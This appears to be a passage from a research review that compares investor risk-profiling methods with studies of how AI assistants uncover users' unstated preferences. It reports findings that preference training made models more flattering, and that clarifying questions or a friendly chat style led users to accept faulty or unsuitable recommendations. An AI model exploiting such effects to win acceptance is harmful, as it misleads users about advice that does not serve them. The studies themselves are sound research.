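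DOSE is the clearest case of a design that improves the measurement rather than just shifting the answers. But its estimates can be compared with true values only in simulations. With real people, the best available evidence of accuracy is stability, and a stable answer can still be a stable response to one format. DOSE also starts from a mathematical model of preferences, and if a person's choices don't fit that model, choosing questions cleverly won't correct the mismatch.

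It may also help to measure how people weigh losses against gains, rather than their risk aversion. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) found that such a measure was about as stable as measures of risk aversion and better at predicting behaviour outside the survey. People who minded losses less were more likely to report recent gambling and held more of their assets in shares. They also reported more financial shocks, so an adviser shouldn't take a client's tolerance of losses as a sign that the client can afford losses.

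### Watching possible returns

All these methods describe risk with words and numbers, whereas simulated outcomes let people see it. A person clicks a button to see how an investment might have done in one year, then clicks again for another year. After enough clicks, she has some feeling for how often large losses occur.

Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley published the best-known study of this method in 2013. An earlier version, Haisley, Kaufmann and Weber (2011), *The role of experience sampling and graphical displays*, describes four ways of presenting a risky fund: numbers, sampled returns, a graph, and a simulation that combined all three. Participants then divided money between this fund and a safe one. Those who had sampled returns or used the simulation put more in the risky fund and were willing to take similar risks in later allocations.

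People who used the simulation answered questions about the expected return and the chance of a loss more accurately, but judged the chance of a high gain less accurately, underestimating it.

Small samples could explain some effects of this kind. *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015) reports that participants in the 2013 study could stop whenever they liked and drew 14.5 returns on average. In the 2015 paper's data, the index lost more than 20% in 9.4% of years. At that rate, about a quarter of people who drew 14 or 15 returns would never see such a loss. The 2013 simulation later showed participants the full distribution, but their own draws may have made a stronger impression.

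Bradbury and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring 130 draws of simulated returns. In their main experiment, 105 students in Zurich invested about 20 Swiss francs in one of five products. One paid a fixed 3.6%. Three tracked part of a share index while protecting 100%, 90% or 80% of the money. The last was the index itself, with no protection. The students chose a product after reading full descriptions, then made the draws and chose again.

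After the simulation, 37 students chose a riskier product and 17 a safer one. If choosing twice without the simulation would move as many students toward risk as away from it, about 17 of the 37 riskier choices could be noise, leaving a net shift of 20 students. The students also understood the risks and returns better, and on average they didn't regret taking more risk.

Simulated experience affected choices in two study designs, one comparing groups and the other following the same people through an experiment of about an hour. Neither result shows that the second choice was closer to what a student would want over 20 years with her own savings at stake, although better knowledge of an investment should help people choose. Some students may have corrected a mistaken perception of risk, while others may have grown used to losses that cost them nothing.

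### Simulated outcomes in a pension survey

Van Seumeren and Webers tried the method in hour-long interviews with 13 Dutch people who were building up or receiving a pension. Each person explained their thinking aloud while using three displays. One showed bad, expected and good outcomes as three bars. Another, the Pension Builder, showed the whole spread of outcomes as 100 blocks. The last showed 100 possible paths to retirement as a fan, after people had clicked through 20 possible pensions one at a time.

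Most participants found the clicking unintuitive, and several found it tiresome. Some understood what they had been looking at only when the whole fan appeared. Nobody mentioned the 20 outcomes when choosing a level of risk. The researchers conclude that this form of the method is not yet ready for pension surveys.

Thirteen interviews can't show whether the simulation changed the average choice, and measuring that was not the study's aim. The simulation was also much weaker than the Zurich version, with 20 outcomes instead of 130 and no payment that depended on the choice. But the interviews revealed a practical problem. Pension members wondered why they had to click 20 times, while students may click 130 times in a paid experiment. Most people invited to the real surveys already don't finish them.

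The fan caused another problem for some of the youngest people. Because they had decades of investment ahead of them, the best outcomes seemed unrealistically high, and a few chose a safer profile as a result. A fund would record this as low risk tolerance, although these members turned down the risk because they didn't believe the forecast.

### Choosing a spread of outcomes

Sharpe, Goldstein and Blythe introduced the distribution builder in 2000, and Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe tested it on working adults in *Choosing outcomes versus choosing products* (2008). A person arranges markers that represent her possible incomes in retirement, instead of choosing an investment. The arrangement has to be affordable, so moving some markers to a higher income means moving others lower. Her finished arrangement shows how much risk of a low income she would accept for a chance of a high one.

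The Dutch Pension Builder is based on this idea but gives people less freedom. They move a slider between more certainty and a higher expected pension, which rearranges the 100 blocks. In the interviews, the slider had nine positions, so people chose among nine ready-made spreads instead of building their own.

In this design, each position can correspond to an investment policy, which removes one source of error because the fund doesn't need to guess what a member means by "balanced" or convert a rating into γ. But the member's choice still depends on the fund's forecast of returns. If the fund became more optimistic, the same policy would produce a more attractive set of blocks, and a member might choose more risk without having become more tolerant of it.

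Donkers, Dellaert and Lim (2025), in *Measuring individual pension plan participants' risk aversion*, compared the Pension Builder with two other methods, one a choice between lotteries like Alserda's and the other a sequence like the construction fund's. Members appeared more risk-averse with the Pension Builder than with the other two, which gave similar averages. The correlations between the three methods were low, and the differences were large enough to change a fund's investments. Alserda and colleagues' conclusion that pension plans invest too safely might therefore have been different if the plans had used the Pension Builder.

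Members were more satisfied with the Pension Builder and felt that it matched their preferences better. This is useful because members who think the result describes them may be more willing to accept the policy. But people can feel that a tool matches their preferences even when it has measured them wrongly, so we can't use their satisfaction to tell which of the three values of γ is right.

The interviews also showed that people can easily misread the blocks. A taller column meant a more likely pension, but some people couldn't see why a lower pension had a taller column. The screen included a written explanation, but people often skimmed or skipped such text, and the younger ones read hardly any. The nine positions overwhelmed some people. Two moved the slider only twice and stopped because the choice felt right.

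Five of the 13 preferred the Pension Builder, five the three bars and three the fan. People interested in financial matters tended to want more detail. Van Seumeren and Webers recommend fitting the display to the audience and making it understandable without the text. They work for the pension administrator APG, which uses the three bars in its own surveys, but they don't claim the bars are best for everyone.

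### When one γ is not enough

Most of these methods produce a single γ for each person. They assume constant relative risk aversion, meaning that a person would risk the same share of her money whether she was rich or poor. One way to test this is to repeat the questions at another income. Berkeljon did this with students in a master's thesis, using two hypothetical incomes.

The assumption that a person's risk aversion stays the same across income levels failed for most participants in a later study of Dutch pension members, *One gamma for all?* (2025). Average risk aversion was similar at low and high incomes, but about 80% of participants were either more or less willing to take risks at a higher income. The study found no convincing evidence that most of these differences arose because people wanted to protect a minimum income before taking any risk.

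Some of the 80% may reflect noise. If everyone's γ were constant, and each measurement put a person in the correct band half the time and in each neighbouring band a quarter of the time, two measurements would still fall in different bands 62.5% of the time. To find out how many people depart from the assumption, researchers need to know how often the same person changes her answer when her income stays the same.

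If the departures are real, even a perfect measurement of γ at today's income could lead to the wrong portfolio after a promotion or a job loss. The fund would have to ask questions about more than one income level, which would make an already difficult survey longer.

Funds also have to decide whether γ applies to the whole pension or only to the part they invest. Suppose two members both want 40% of their total pension to depend on risky investments. The nearly risk-free state pension provides half of the first member's total and a fifth of the second's. The fund would have to put 80% of the first member's occupational pension at risk, but only 50% of the second's. If their preferences instead apply only to income above the state pension, the same policy could suit both.

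### Better measurement and different answers

A fund choosing among these designs has reason to start with a plain question about pensions, because people understand it and their answers agree well with other measures. If the fund also needs a value of γ, adaptive questions that allow for mistaken answers have the best evidence of accuracy. The fund should show members the resulting range of pensions before acting on either answer, since the studies disagree most about the level of risk people want.

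The table separates evidence that a design improves or supports measurement from evidence that it only changes the answers.

| Design | Evidence of good measurement | Evidence of changed answers | Not tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rating | Fairly stable; best link with Dutch financial records; pension version agrees well with other measures | Results depend on whether the question concerns pensions or character | Which γ a rating stands for |
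| Falk and colleagues' module | Questions chosen to predict students' paid choices | None | Whether questions chosen to match real portfolios would work better |
| Composite score | Less noise; stronger links with age, income and education | Reversing the plan question moves average γ from 2.56 to 3.68 | Stability over time; links with members' actual finances |
| Simple adaptive sequence | Correlation of about 0.5 with a single choice from a list | Much higher γ than the list; boat game makes little difference | Whether members repeat their choices later |
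| DOSE | Twice as accurate in simulations; more stable and faster in a survey of 2,000 | Stronger link between risk aversion and reasoning ability | Whether it leads to more suitable pensions |
| Simulated outcomes | Better understanding of average returns and losses | More people choose riskier investments | Whether the bolder choice suits them years later |
| Pension Builder | Members are more satisfied and feel better represented | Higher γ than two lottery methods | Whether satisfied members gave more accurate answers |

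## How well AI assistants uncover goals the user has not stated

An assistant can uncover a user's unstated goal by asking. It can also infer the goal from the rest of the conversation, from stored information about the user, or from what it learned in training about typical users.

### One request, four sources of information

Suppose the assistant must again choose between the traveller's two flights to Lisbon, one for €130 that lands at eleven and one for €190 that lands at six, but does not know about her mother's dinner at eight.

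If the assistant asks whether she has plans for Friday evening, she will mention the dinner, but a question may also influence what she later accepts.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to choose a flight, and that morning she had asked it to help her write a birthday card to her mother. The card doesn't show where or when the family will celebrate, so the assistant can't choose a flight from it, but it could ask whether the trip is for the birthday. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) tests a more ambitious kind of inference. An assistant drafts an email or a summary, compares it with the user's own version, and infers the user's preferences from the differences.

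The assistant's stored memory might include a note that the user's mother lives in Lisbon, which would make the birthday card much more informative. It might also include the user's last four bookings, all for the cheapest flight. Those bookings suggest the wrong goal, and they can't show by themselves why she chose them.

Without this information, the assistant has to rely on its training. If most weekend travellers dislike landing late, it will suggest the six o'clock flight, and she will get to the dinner by luck. The same suggestion would cost a traveller with a free evening €60 with no benefit.

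### Tests with hidden preferences

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark with three tasks. In one, the assistant plays 20 Questions to guess an object. In another, it answers a request, such as one for a restaurant recommendation, from a user with one to three hidden preferences. In the last, it summarises a text for a user with hidden preferences about the summary.

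The language model GPT-4o plays the user, who answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. After every exchange, the assistant gives its best answer. GPT-4o also acts as the judge, and in that role it is given the hidden information and decides whether the answer is satisfactory.

Tsaknakis and colleagues tested four small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They summarise the success rates as 32% to 98%, though some individual results were lower. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but 20% to 50% on shopping.

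The order of the questions affected how soon the assistants uncovered a preference. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini started with broad questions and asked about diet in its third. Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions of India, then dishes from one region, then festivals, and didn't ask about diet until its fifth question. The assistants also often found a preference but then failed to apply it or applied only part of it, much as advisers lose information between a client's answer and her portfolio.

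The scoring is generous because the judge ends the conversation at the first satisfactory answer. An assistant booking a real flight gets no such signal and has to decide when it knows enough. Repeated attempts also give the tested assistant more chances to pass by mistake. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of bad answers, an assistant that learned nothing would have about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

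*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on ten kinds of task. The models could use up to five turns but asked only 1.42 questions on average. In 29% of cases, the model's personalised answer matched the user's preferences less well than a generic answer. The simulated users' preferences varied with the situation, so the same person might want technical terms while studying and plain language in an emergency. But it isn't obvious which preferences matter in a given situation. Three people who checked a sample of the scenarios agreed only moderately.

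### Whether assistants ask, and whether asking helps

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026) examines what happens when a person gives incomplete instructions because she misunderstands the situation. In one example, a woman tells a banking chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot pays immediately from her current account, and she incurs overdraft fees.

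Sikes and Sreedharan created 500 planning problems of this kind, 100 in each of five settings, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. They gave each model some of the person's goals, the plan she expected and a description of the true starting position, and asked it to name all her goals.

No model asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence about ordinary conversations because the instructions told the models to name the goals straight away. The researchers then told some of the models to ask questions, which another language model answered on the person's behalf. The researchers tried two wordings of the final instruction. The table shows results for the two models that completed most of the problems, averaged over the five settings.

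| Model | Wording | Every goal right without questions | Every goal right after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | First | 18% | 24% |
| Gemma | Second | 12% | 27% |
| Qwen | First | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen | Second | 23% | 24% |

Asking questions helped Gemma but made little difference to Qwen or made it worse. With the first wording, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 11% before asking to 36% after. Some of the simulated person's replies were misleading, while others listed the goals and left the model little to work out. All the models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and fairly small, so these results don't show what the strongest commercial assistants would do.

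### Simulated users who have already decided

In each of these tests, researchers fixed the user's preferences or goals before the conversation began. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) includes a simulated engineer with 43 listed preferences, such as seeing the answer before the explanation.

Such lists build the stable-trait view into the test. The true score, which nobody can observe in a real person, is recorded in advance, and the simulated user reports it when the assistant asks the right question. The test can therefore measure how quickly an assistant finds a settled preference, but it can't show what happens when the user hasn't decided or when the wording of a question changes what the user prefers.

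Some tests let the user's requests change or conflict, but they still rely on a predetermined right answer. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the user's request changes during the conversation, but the researchers start from a final request with a known answer and work backwards to construct the earlier ones. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduces conflicting preferences and scores how well the model follows one of them. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) leaves changing preferences and a long-term study with people to future work.

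*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to simulating an undecided user. The user's preferences form a tree that runs from general to specific. For example, she may at first know only that she wants a poem with an animal in it. A draft about a dog makes her realise that she wants a pet, and only then can she discover that the pet should be a cat. Assistants that mostly asked open questions did poorly because she couldn't answer them. Offering concrete options worked better.

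Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how people discover preferences, not how they construct them. In their model, the user's preferences exist from the start, so the assistant can't lead the user to want something new.

The researchers also tested their trained assistant against two versions without the training, using 75 people who did short writing tasks. Average satisfaction was highest with the trained assistant, and 84% of its users rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary version and 72% for a version instructed to help people explore. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

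Only four of the 75 conversations contained a clear reversal of preference, which Kim and colleagues take as support for their model. But people can construct a preference without reversing it. Someone who settled happily on a cat might have been just as happy with a dog if the assistant had shown her a dog first. To test this, researchers would have to vary which option similar people see first and compare what they end up wanting.

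### The case for simulation

Simulation lets researchers test every model with the same user and score its answers against a list of what that user wants. They would have no such list for an undecided user.

Simulation is also much cheaper, which is why Sikes and Sreedharan used a model in place of a person. *PrefDisco* has about 10,000 scenarios. Paying people £12 an hour to take one model through all of them, at five minutes each, would cost about £10,000. Simulation also spares people from dealing with half-trained assistants that might be unsafe, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026).

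These advantages are useful only if simulated users behave enough like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in an existing customer-service test with 451 people. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave more details in each message, complained less and were more polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of those from people.

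The people in this study were also playing customers, with goals the researchers gave them. The comparison shows that simulated customers are too easy to deal with, but it didn't include anyone who was deciding what they really wanted.

Simulators also differ from one another. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies in the same conversations. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant challenged their position and 8.2% after it agreed with them. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Another GPT simulator and two based on Claude were closer to real users in this respect, so researchers need to check each simulator separately.

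A better user simulator can produce a better assistant. Suh and colleagues first trained an assistant using a language model instructed to act as a user. In tests with 283 people, that assistant won only 51% of comparisons with its untrained version. When they used a simulator fitted to real users' messages, the figure rose to 58%. But this simulator also received, at the start of each conversation, a summary of what a real user had wanted, which another model had written from the conversation history. The simulator could therefore start with a goal that the real user worked out only halfway through.

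### Memory and profiles tested on real people

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which 87 people judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to notes about the person and one without.

| Instructions to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
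| Use memory only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The results also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people tended to prefer answers that used memory when Claude Opus 5 wrote them, but not when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The researchers chose questions where memory substantially changed the answer, so the study doesn't show how often memory matters in everyday use. Automatic judges chose the answers with memory considerably more often than people did, so benchmarks that rely on such judges may not reflect what people prefer.

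Three other studies use PRISM, a public collection of ratings from late 2023. About 1,500 people from 75 countries said what they wanted from an AI model, then talked to several models and scored the models' answers from 1 to 100.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of these people two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary model, and another received a written description of the person. The researchers trained a third on everyone's ratings together and a fourth to adapt to each person's own ratings. People preferred both trained models to the other two, but adapting to the individual added little beyond training on everyone's ratings.

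This result favours relying on what typical users want, although training on ratings also made the models wordier and more flattering, which people reward in a short conversation but may not want in the long run. In a survey, participants viewed assistants that ask about their preferences more favourably than those that infer them from sources such as past chats.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real participants did, but they predicted individual people's choices poorly.

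### What people say they want and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the closest counterpart to research on the predictive validity of suitability questionnaires. It compares what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with the scores they later gave to 29,347 answers.

The survey covered seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety. It didn't cover length, which had the strongest link with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher.

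Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the text itself, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign that an answer was factual and informative. People who said a quality was important to them didn't reliably reward these signs more than other people did. But they did favour answers from models that other participants considered strong on that quality. Their stated priorities therefore indicated which broad impressions they would reward, but not which features of a particular answer.

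Specific requests were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. An assistant would therefore learn more from a user's complaint that an answer was too long than from a "concise" setting the user had ticked.

Even so, knowing about an individual participant hardly helped to predict her choices. The most useful personal information raised the proportion of correct predictions by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct prediction in 770. A better model of people in general raised it by 1.11 points. Participants differed consistently in how much they liked long answers, but the typical participant had only six conversations. That is too few to estimate individual tastes well, so an assistant with years of conversations might do better.

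### Whether raters agree with themselves

An assistant's knowledge of typical users also comes partly from people's answers to questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce responses that people would rate highly. If the format of the question affects the ratings, it also affects what the model learns about typical users.

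In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected scores for single answers and choices between pairs of answers, and the two methods implied different preferences about 60% of the time. The gamblers in Las Vegas were inconsistent in a similar way when they chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

Many developers may not know how serious the problem is in their own data. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major papers on this kind of training don't report how much their raters agree.

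In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same material more than once. In the PRISM dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of such pairs. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers then sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges by likely cause. In 25 cases, including the greetings, they judged that the person had no real opinion. In 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For instance, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem either balanced or evasive. The sorting depends on the researchers' judgement, but the distinction matters because a preference formed on the spot is evidence of what the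 person cares about, and a rating with no opinion behind it is not.

Wording had an effect too. In a second collection, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

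Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The scale may explain part of this, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't contradict herself by much. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent raters leads to a better model.

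*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also includes a small retest. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% of the time if their first preference had been strong. If the strength of preferences follows a bell curve and nobody declares a tie, agreement and reliability have a simple relationship:

agreement = ½ + arcsin(reliability) ÷ π

Agreement of 68% then corresponds to a reliability of about 0.54, which is closer to the 0.61 for self-rated risk tolerance than to the 0.25 for choice tasks. With only 75 comparisons, the true reliability could be from about 0.2 to 0.8.

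Averaging the judgements of many raters reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a format effect that pushes most raters the same way. Averaging also hides disagreements about what words mean. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, much as clients and advisers disagree about what "balanced" means.

### What carries over from clients to users

Researchers have found several of the same problems in AI assistants and investor risk profiling. What people say they want in general only weakly predicts how they rate an assistant's answers, and specific requests are more informative. In the Dutch pension surveys, a question about pension contributions worked better than one about being careful. Raters contradict their own earlier judgements, and their answers depend on format and wording. Groups are easier to predict than individuals. Assistants also lose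 track of preferences that users have already stated, though the evidence comes from simulated users.

Other parallels are only analogies. None of these studies shows that users have anything like the stable general factor R, and none followed users through a shock like the 2008 crash to see whether a stored profile stayed accurate. A default should make a user's choices less informative, as it does with investors, but these studies didn't measure how often users accept an assistant's suggestion without thinking. The raters' inconsistency fits the view that users form preferences while an assistant questions them, but none of the studies tested this directly.

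The numbers from investor research don't apply to AI assistants. The reliability of 0.61 is an average for certain questions and groups of people, and an assistant may word its question differently each time. The risky-share formula has no equivalent, since no equation converts a traveller's answers into a choice of flight. The large differences between Canadian advisers also have no equivalent when a single assistant serves everyone.

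Research on risk tolerance is also of little help in uncovering facts a user hasn't mentioned, such as when her mother's dinner starts, because the researchers already know what to ask about.

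## How being asked changes what the user accepts

Benchmarks of hidden goals measure what an assistant learns from its questions, but not how the questions affect the user. A user who has just explained what she wants may check the result less carefully because she feels understood.

Suppose the traveller to Lisbon has mentioned her mother's dinner, so the assistant plans to book the €190 flight that lands at six. It asks whether she is taking a suitcase, she says yes, and it proposes the same flight with a suitcase for €215. The proposal fits her latest answer but exceeds the €200 limit she set at the start, and she may notice that the suitcase is included but overlook the price.

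### Two questions and a planted fault

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of mistake in 180 people. Each person made three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as renting a flat or arranging a dinner for friends. Half received the assistant's recommendation straight away, and half answered two clarifying questions first.

Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. In one part, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, but could install it herself or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts, and the recommendation followed the user's answers. Where the assistant hadn't asked, the researchers' software chose between the two options at random.

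Each person saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For example, a faulty recommendation for the lock might let the user install it herself, as she wished, but include a bracket that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the fault by comparing each recommendation with them.

| Result | No questions | Two questions |
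|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty ones where the person named the fault | 38% | 30% (difference not significant) |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
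| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

When the assistant asked questions, acceptance rose about as much for correct recommendations as for faulty ones. The gap between the two was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept recommendations, but no worse at telling good ones from bad. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so a survey about trust could have missed the change.

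Among people who answered the assistant's questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation when the fault was in a part the questions had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Among people who answered no questions, 39% accepted a faulty recommendation. Nearly all the extra acceptance therefore involved topics the assistant had asked about.

At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had accepted the faulty part 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. Hindsight may have affected these reports, but a vague suspicion seems to have done little to stop people from accepting the faulty parts.

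The software assembled each recommendation from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, and participants sent a ready-made opening request instead of writing their own. Participants earned about £3 for a single session and didn't have to live in the flat or drive the car, so they had less reason to check than a real buyer. Two thirds of the recommendations were faulty, which is probably far more than a good assistant would produce. The main study covered only broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error, so other mistakes may be even harder to catch.

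### Being asked or getting a better answer

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being asked, because the questions also improved the recommendations. Without questions, recommendations were random picks between two options for each of three preferences, so they matched all three one time in eight. When the user's answers settled two of the three, they matched all three half the time. People who had answered questions therefore had good reason to ask for fewer changes. They asked for changes based on personal taste in 11% of recommendations, compared with 19% without questions.

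Zheng and colleagues think two effects contributed. Answering a question and seeing the answer used can make a topic feel settled, and a recommendation that suits the user's taste can look well considered. They add that people who have already thought about the options may simply read faster.

Advice that fits the user better can influence their decisions even if the AI asks no questions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), advice that drew on the user's context changed people's decisions. Of eight measures of how they saw the AI, only their sense of being influenced changed significantly.

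But the way questions are asked can also make people more likely to accept a portfolio that doesn't suit them. In *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, Hildebrand and Bergner (2020) gave 154 private investors the same risk-profiling questions in the same order, either on an ordinary form or in a chat that thanked them for their answers and used emoticons. Everyone then received a portfolio opposite to their own risk profile, so cautious investors got a growth portfolio and bold investors a safe one. After the chat, 73.4% accepted it, compared with 40.0% after the form. A better fit can't explain this difference. Both groups answered questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether being asked at all affects acceptance.

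Asking more questions can make people follow advice less closely. Breuer, Breuer and Renerken (*In Design and Humans we Trust?*) had participants divide an imaginary €50,000 among investments, answer either one question or 23, and then divide it again after seeing a program's advice. Both groups answered the same question about risk tolerance, and the program based its advice on that answer alone. People who answered 23 questions closed about 9 percentage points less of the gap between their first choice and the recommended portfolio. Their overall trust in the adviser was not significantly different.

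Breuer and colleagues suggest that a long questionnaire without explanation may make the advice seem opaque. This could explain why their result differs from that of Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where people answered only two questions and could see both answers in the recommendation. Questions may increase acceptance only when people can see that their answers affected the advice, though neither study tested this.

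### How to isolate the effect of asking

A better experiment would give everyone recommendations that fit equally well. Researchers could collect people's preferences in two surveys some weeks before the experiment and keep only the people who answered the same way both times. They would then know what each person wanted without the assistant having to ask, and could randomly assign them to five groups.

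| Group | Before the recommendation | Recommendation follows the survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | No, random options |
| B | Nothing | Yes |
| C | The researchers ask two questions on a separate form | Yes |
| D | The assistant asks the same two questions | Yes |
| E | The assistant says it has tailored its answer, but asks nothing | Yes |

If group B accepted more faulty recommendations than group A, the cause would be better fit. A difference between C and B would come from having just thought about the topic, and a difference between D and C from being asked by the assistant itself. Group E would show whether users accept more faulty recommendations just because they believe the answer is tailored. They might, since *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment by Denisova and Cairns in which players who expected an adaptive AI in a game had a better experience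 even when the AI wasn't adaptive.

This experiment would need more people than Zheng and colleagues had. Acceptance rates in their study had a standard deviation of about 35 points between participants, so two groups of 90 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 points. If being asked accounts for half of the 14-point rise, each group would need about 390 people for the same chance of detecting it. The experiment should also make faults rarer and let participants keep what they choose, so that they lose something by accepting carelessly.

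Repeating the experiment over several weeks would show whether people become more careful after finding a few faults. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who repeatedly sought relationship advice from an AI model and found many changes in their attitudes and behaviour, whether or not the model was personalised. A longer experiment would therefore need to keep its comparison groups throughout.

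### Satisfied with the wrong advice

People can feel understood by an adviser that has recorded their goals wrongly or doesn't use them. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university to play investors and kept the data from 60. Each participant read a short story about an investor with three preferences. A small language model, Llama-3.1 8B, then asked questions for about five minutes and recorded what it learned. A human financial expert did the same in nine conversations.

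| Investor in the story | Preferences the expert recorded correctly | Preferences the model recorded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, especially in healthcare | 78% | 78% |
| Wants steady income | 89% | 82% |
| Takes risks on undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model learned almost nothing about the risk-taker. Some participants had confused undervalued shares with fast-growing ones, and others contradicted themselves. For example, an investor might favour companies that sell non-essential goods, whose shares follow the economy, but also ask for shares that don't. When answers conflicted, the model was more likely to record a preference that the investor hadn't expressed. Takayanagi and colleagues suggest that a future version should detect contradictions. It could then ask the investor which wish matters more.

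Participants next discussed four shares with the model and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The average was 0.11 when the model ignored the investor's answers and 0.31 when it used them. Among people whose answers it used, the average was 0.48 if it had recorded more than half of their preferences correctly, and −0.23 if it hadn't.

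A wrong profile may therefore do more harm than no profile. But a participant who misunderstood the story would probably have led the model to a wrong profile and also ranked the shares badly on her own, so the wrong profile may not explain all of the negative figure.

Participants' ratings hardly reflected these differences. Everyone had answered the model's questions, including those whose answers it then ignored. Participants gave an average rating of 5.76 out of 7 for whether the adviser understood their needs when it ignored their answers, and 5.72 when it used them. Overall satisfaction was 5.35 and 5.69 respectively, which was not a significant difference. The study shows that people who had answered questions couldn't tell whether the adviser was using what they said. It can't show that the questions produced the high ratings, because every version asked questions.

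In a second comparison, people were more willing to reuse a cheerful adviser than a cautious one (5.5 against 4.9), although their rankings were further from the expert's with the cheerful adviser (0.12 against 0.26). The difference in rankings could be due to chance, since there were only 31 people and four shares each. The participants were also role-playing with a small model, and people investing their own savings might notice bad advice sooner. Even so, a high rating is weak evidence that a company's assistant has learned the right goals. A client can likewise be content with an adviser who has misunderstood the word "balanced".

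### Asking, then checking

*Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) cites an older study of voice search in which clarifying questions improved people's experience even when they didn't improve the results. A company that chose its assistant's questions by user satisfaction could therefore end up with questions that users like but that don't improve the recommendations. The company should also give testers some recommendations with deliberate errors, and record how often they accept the faulty ones and the correct ones.

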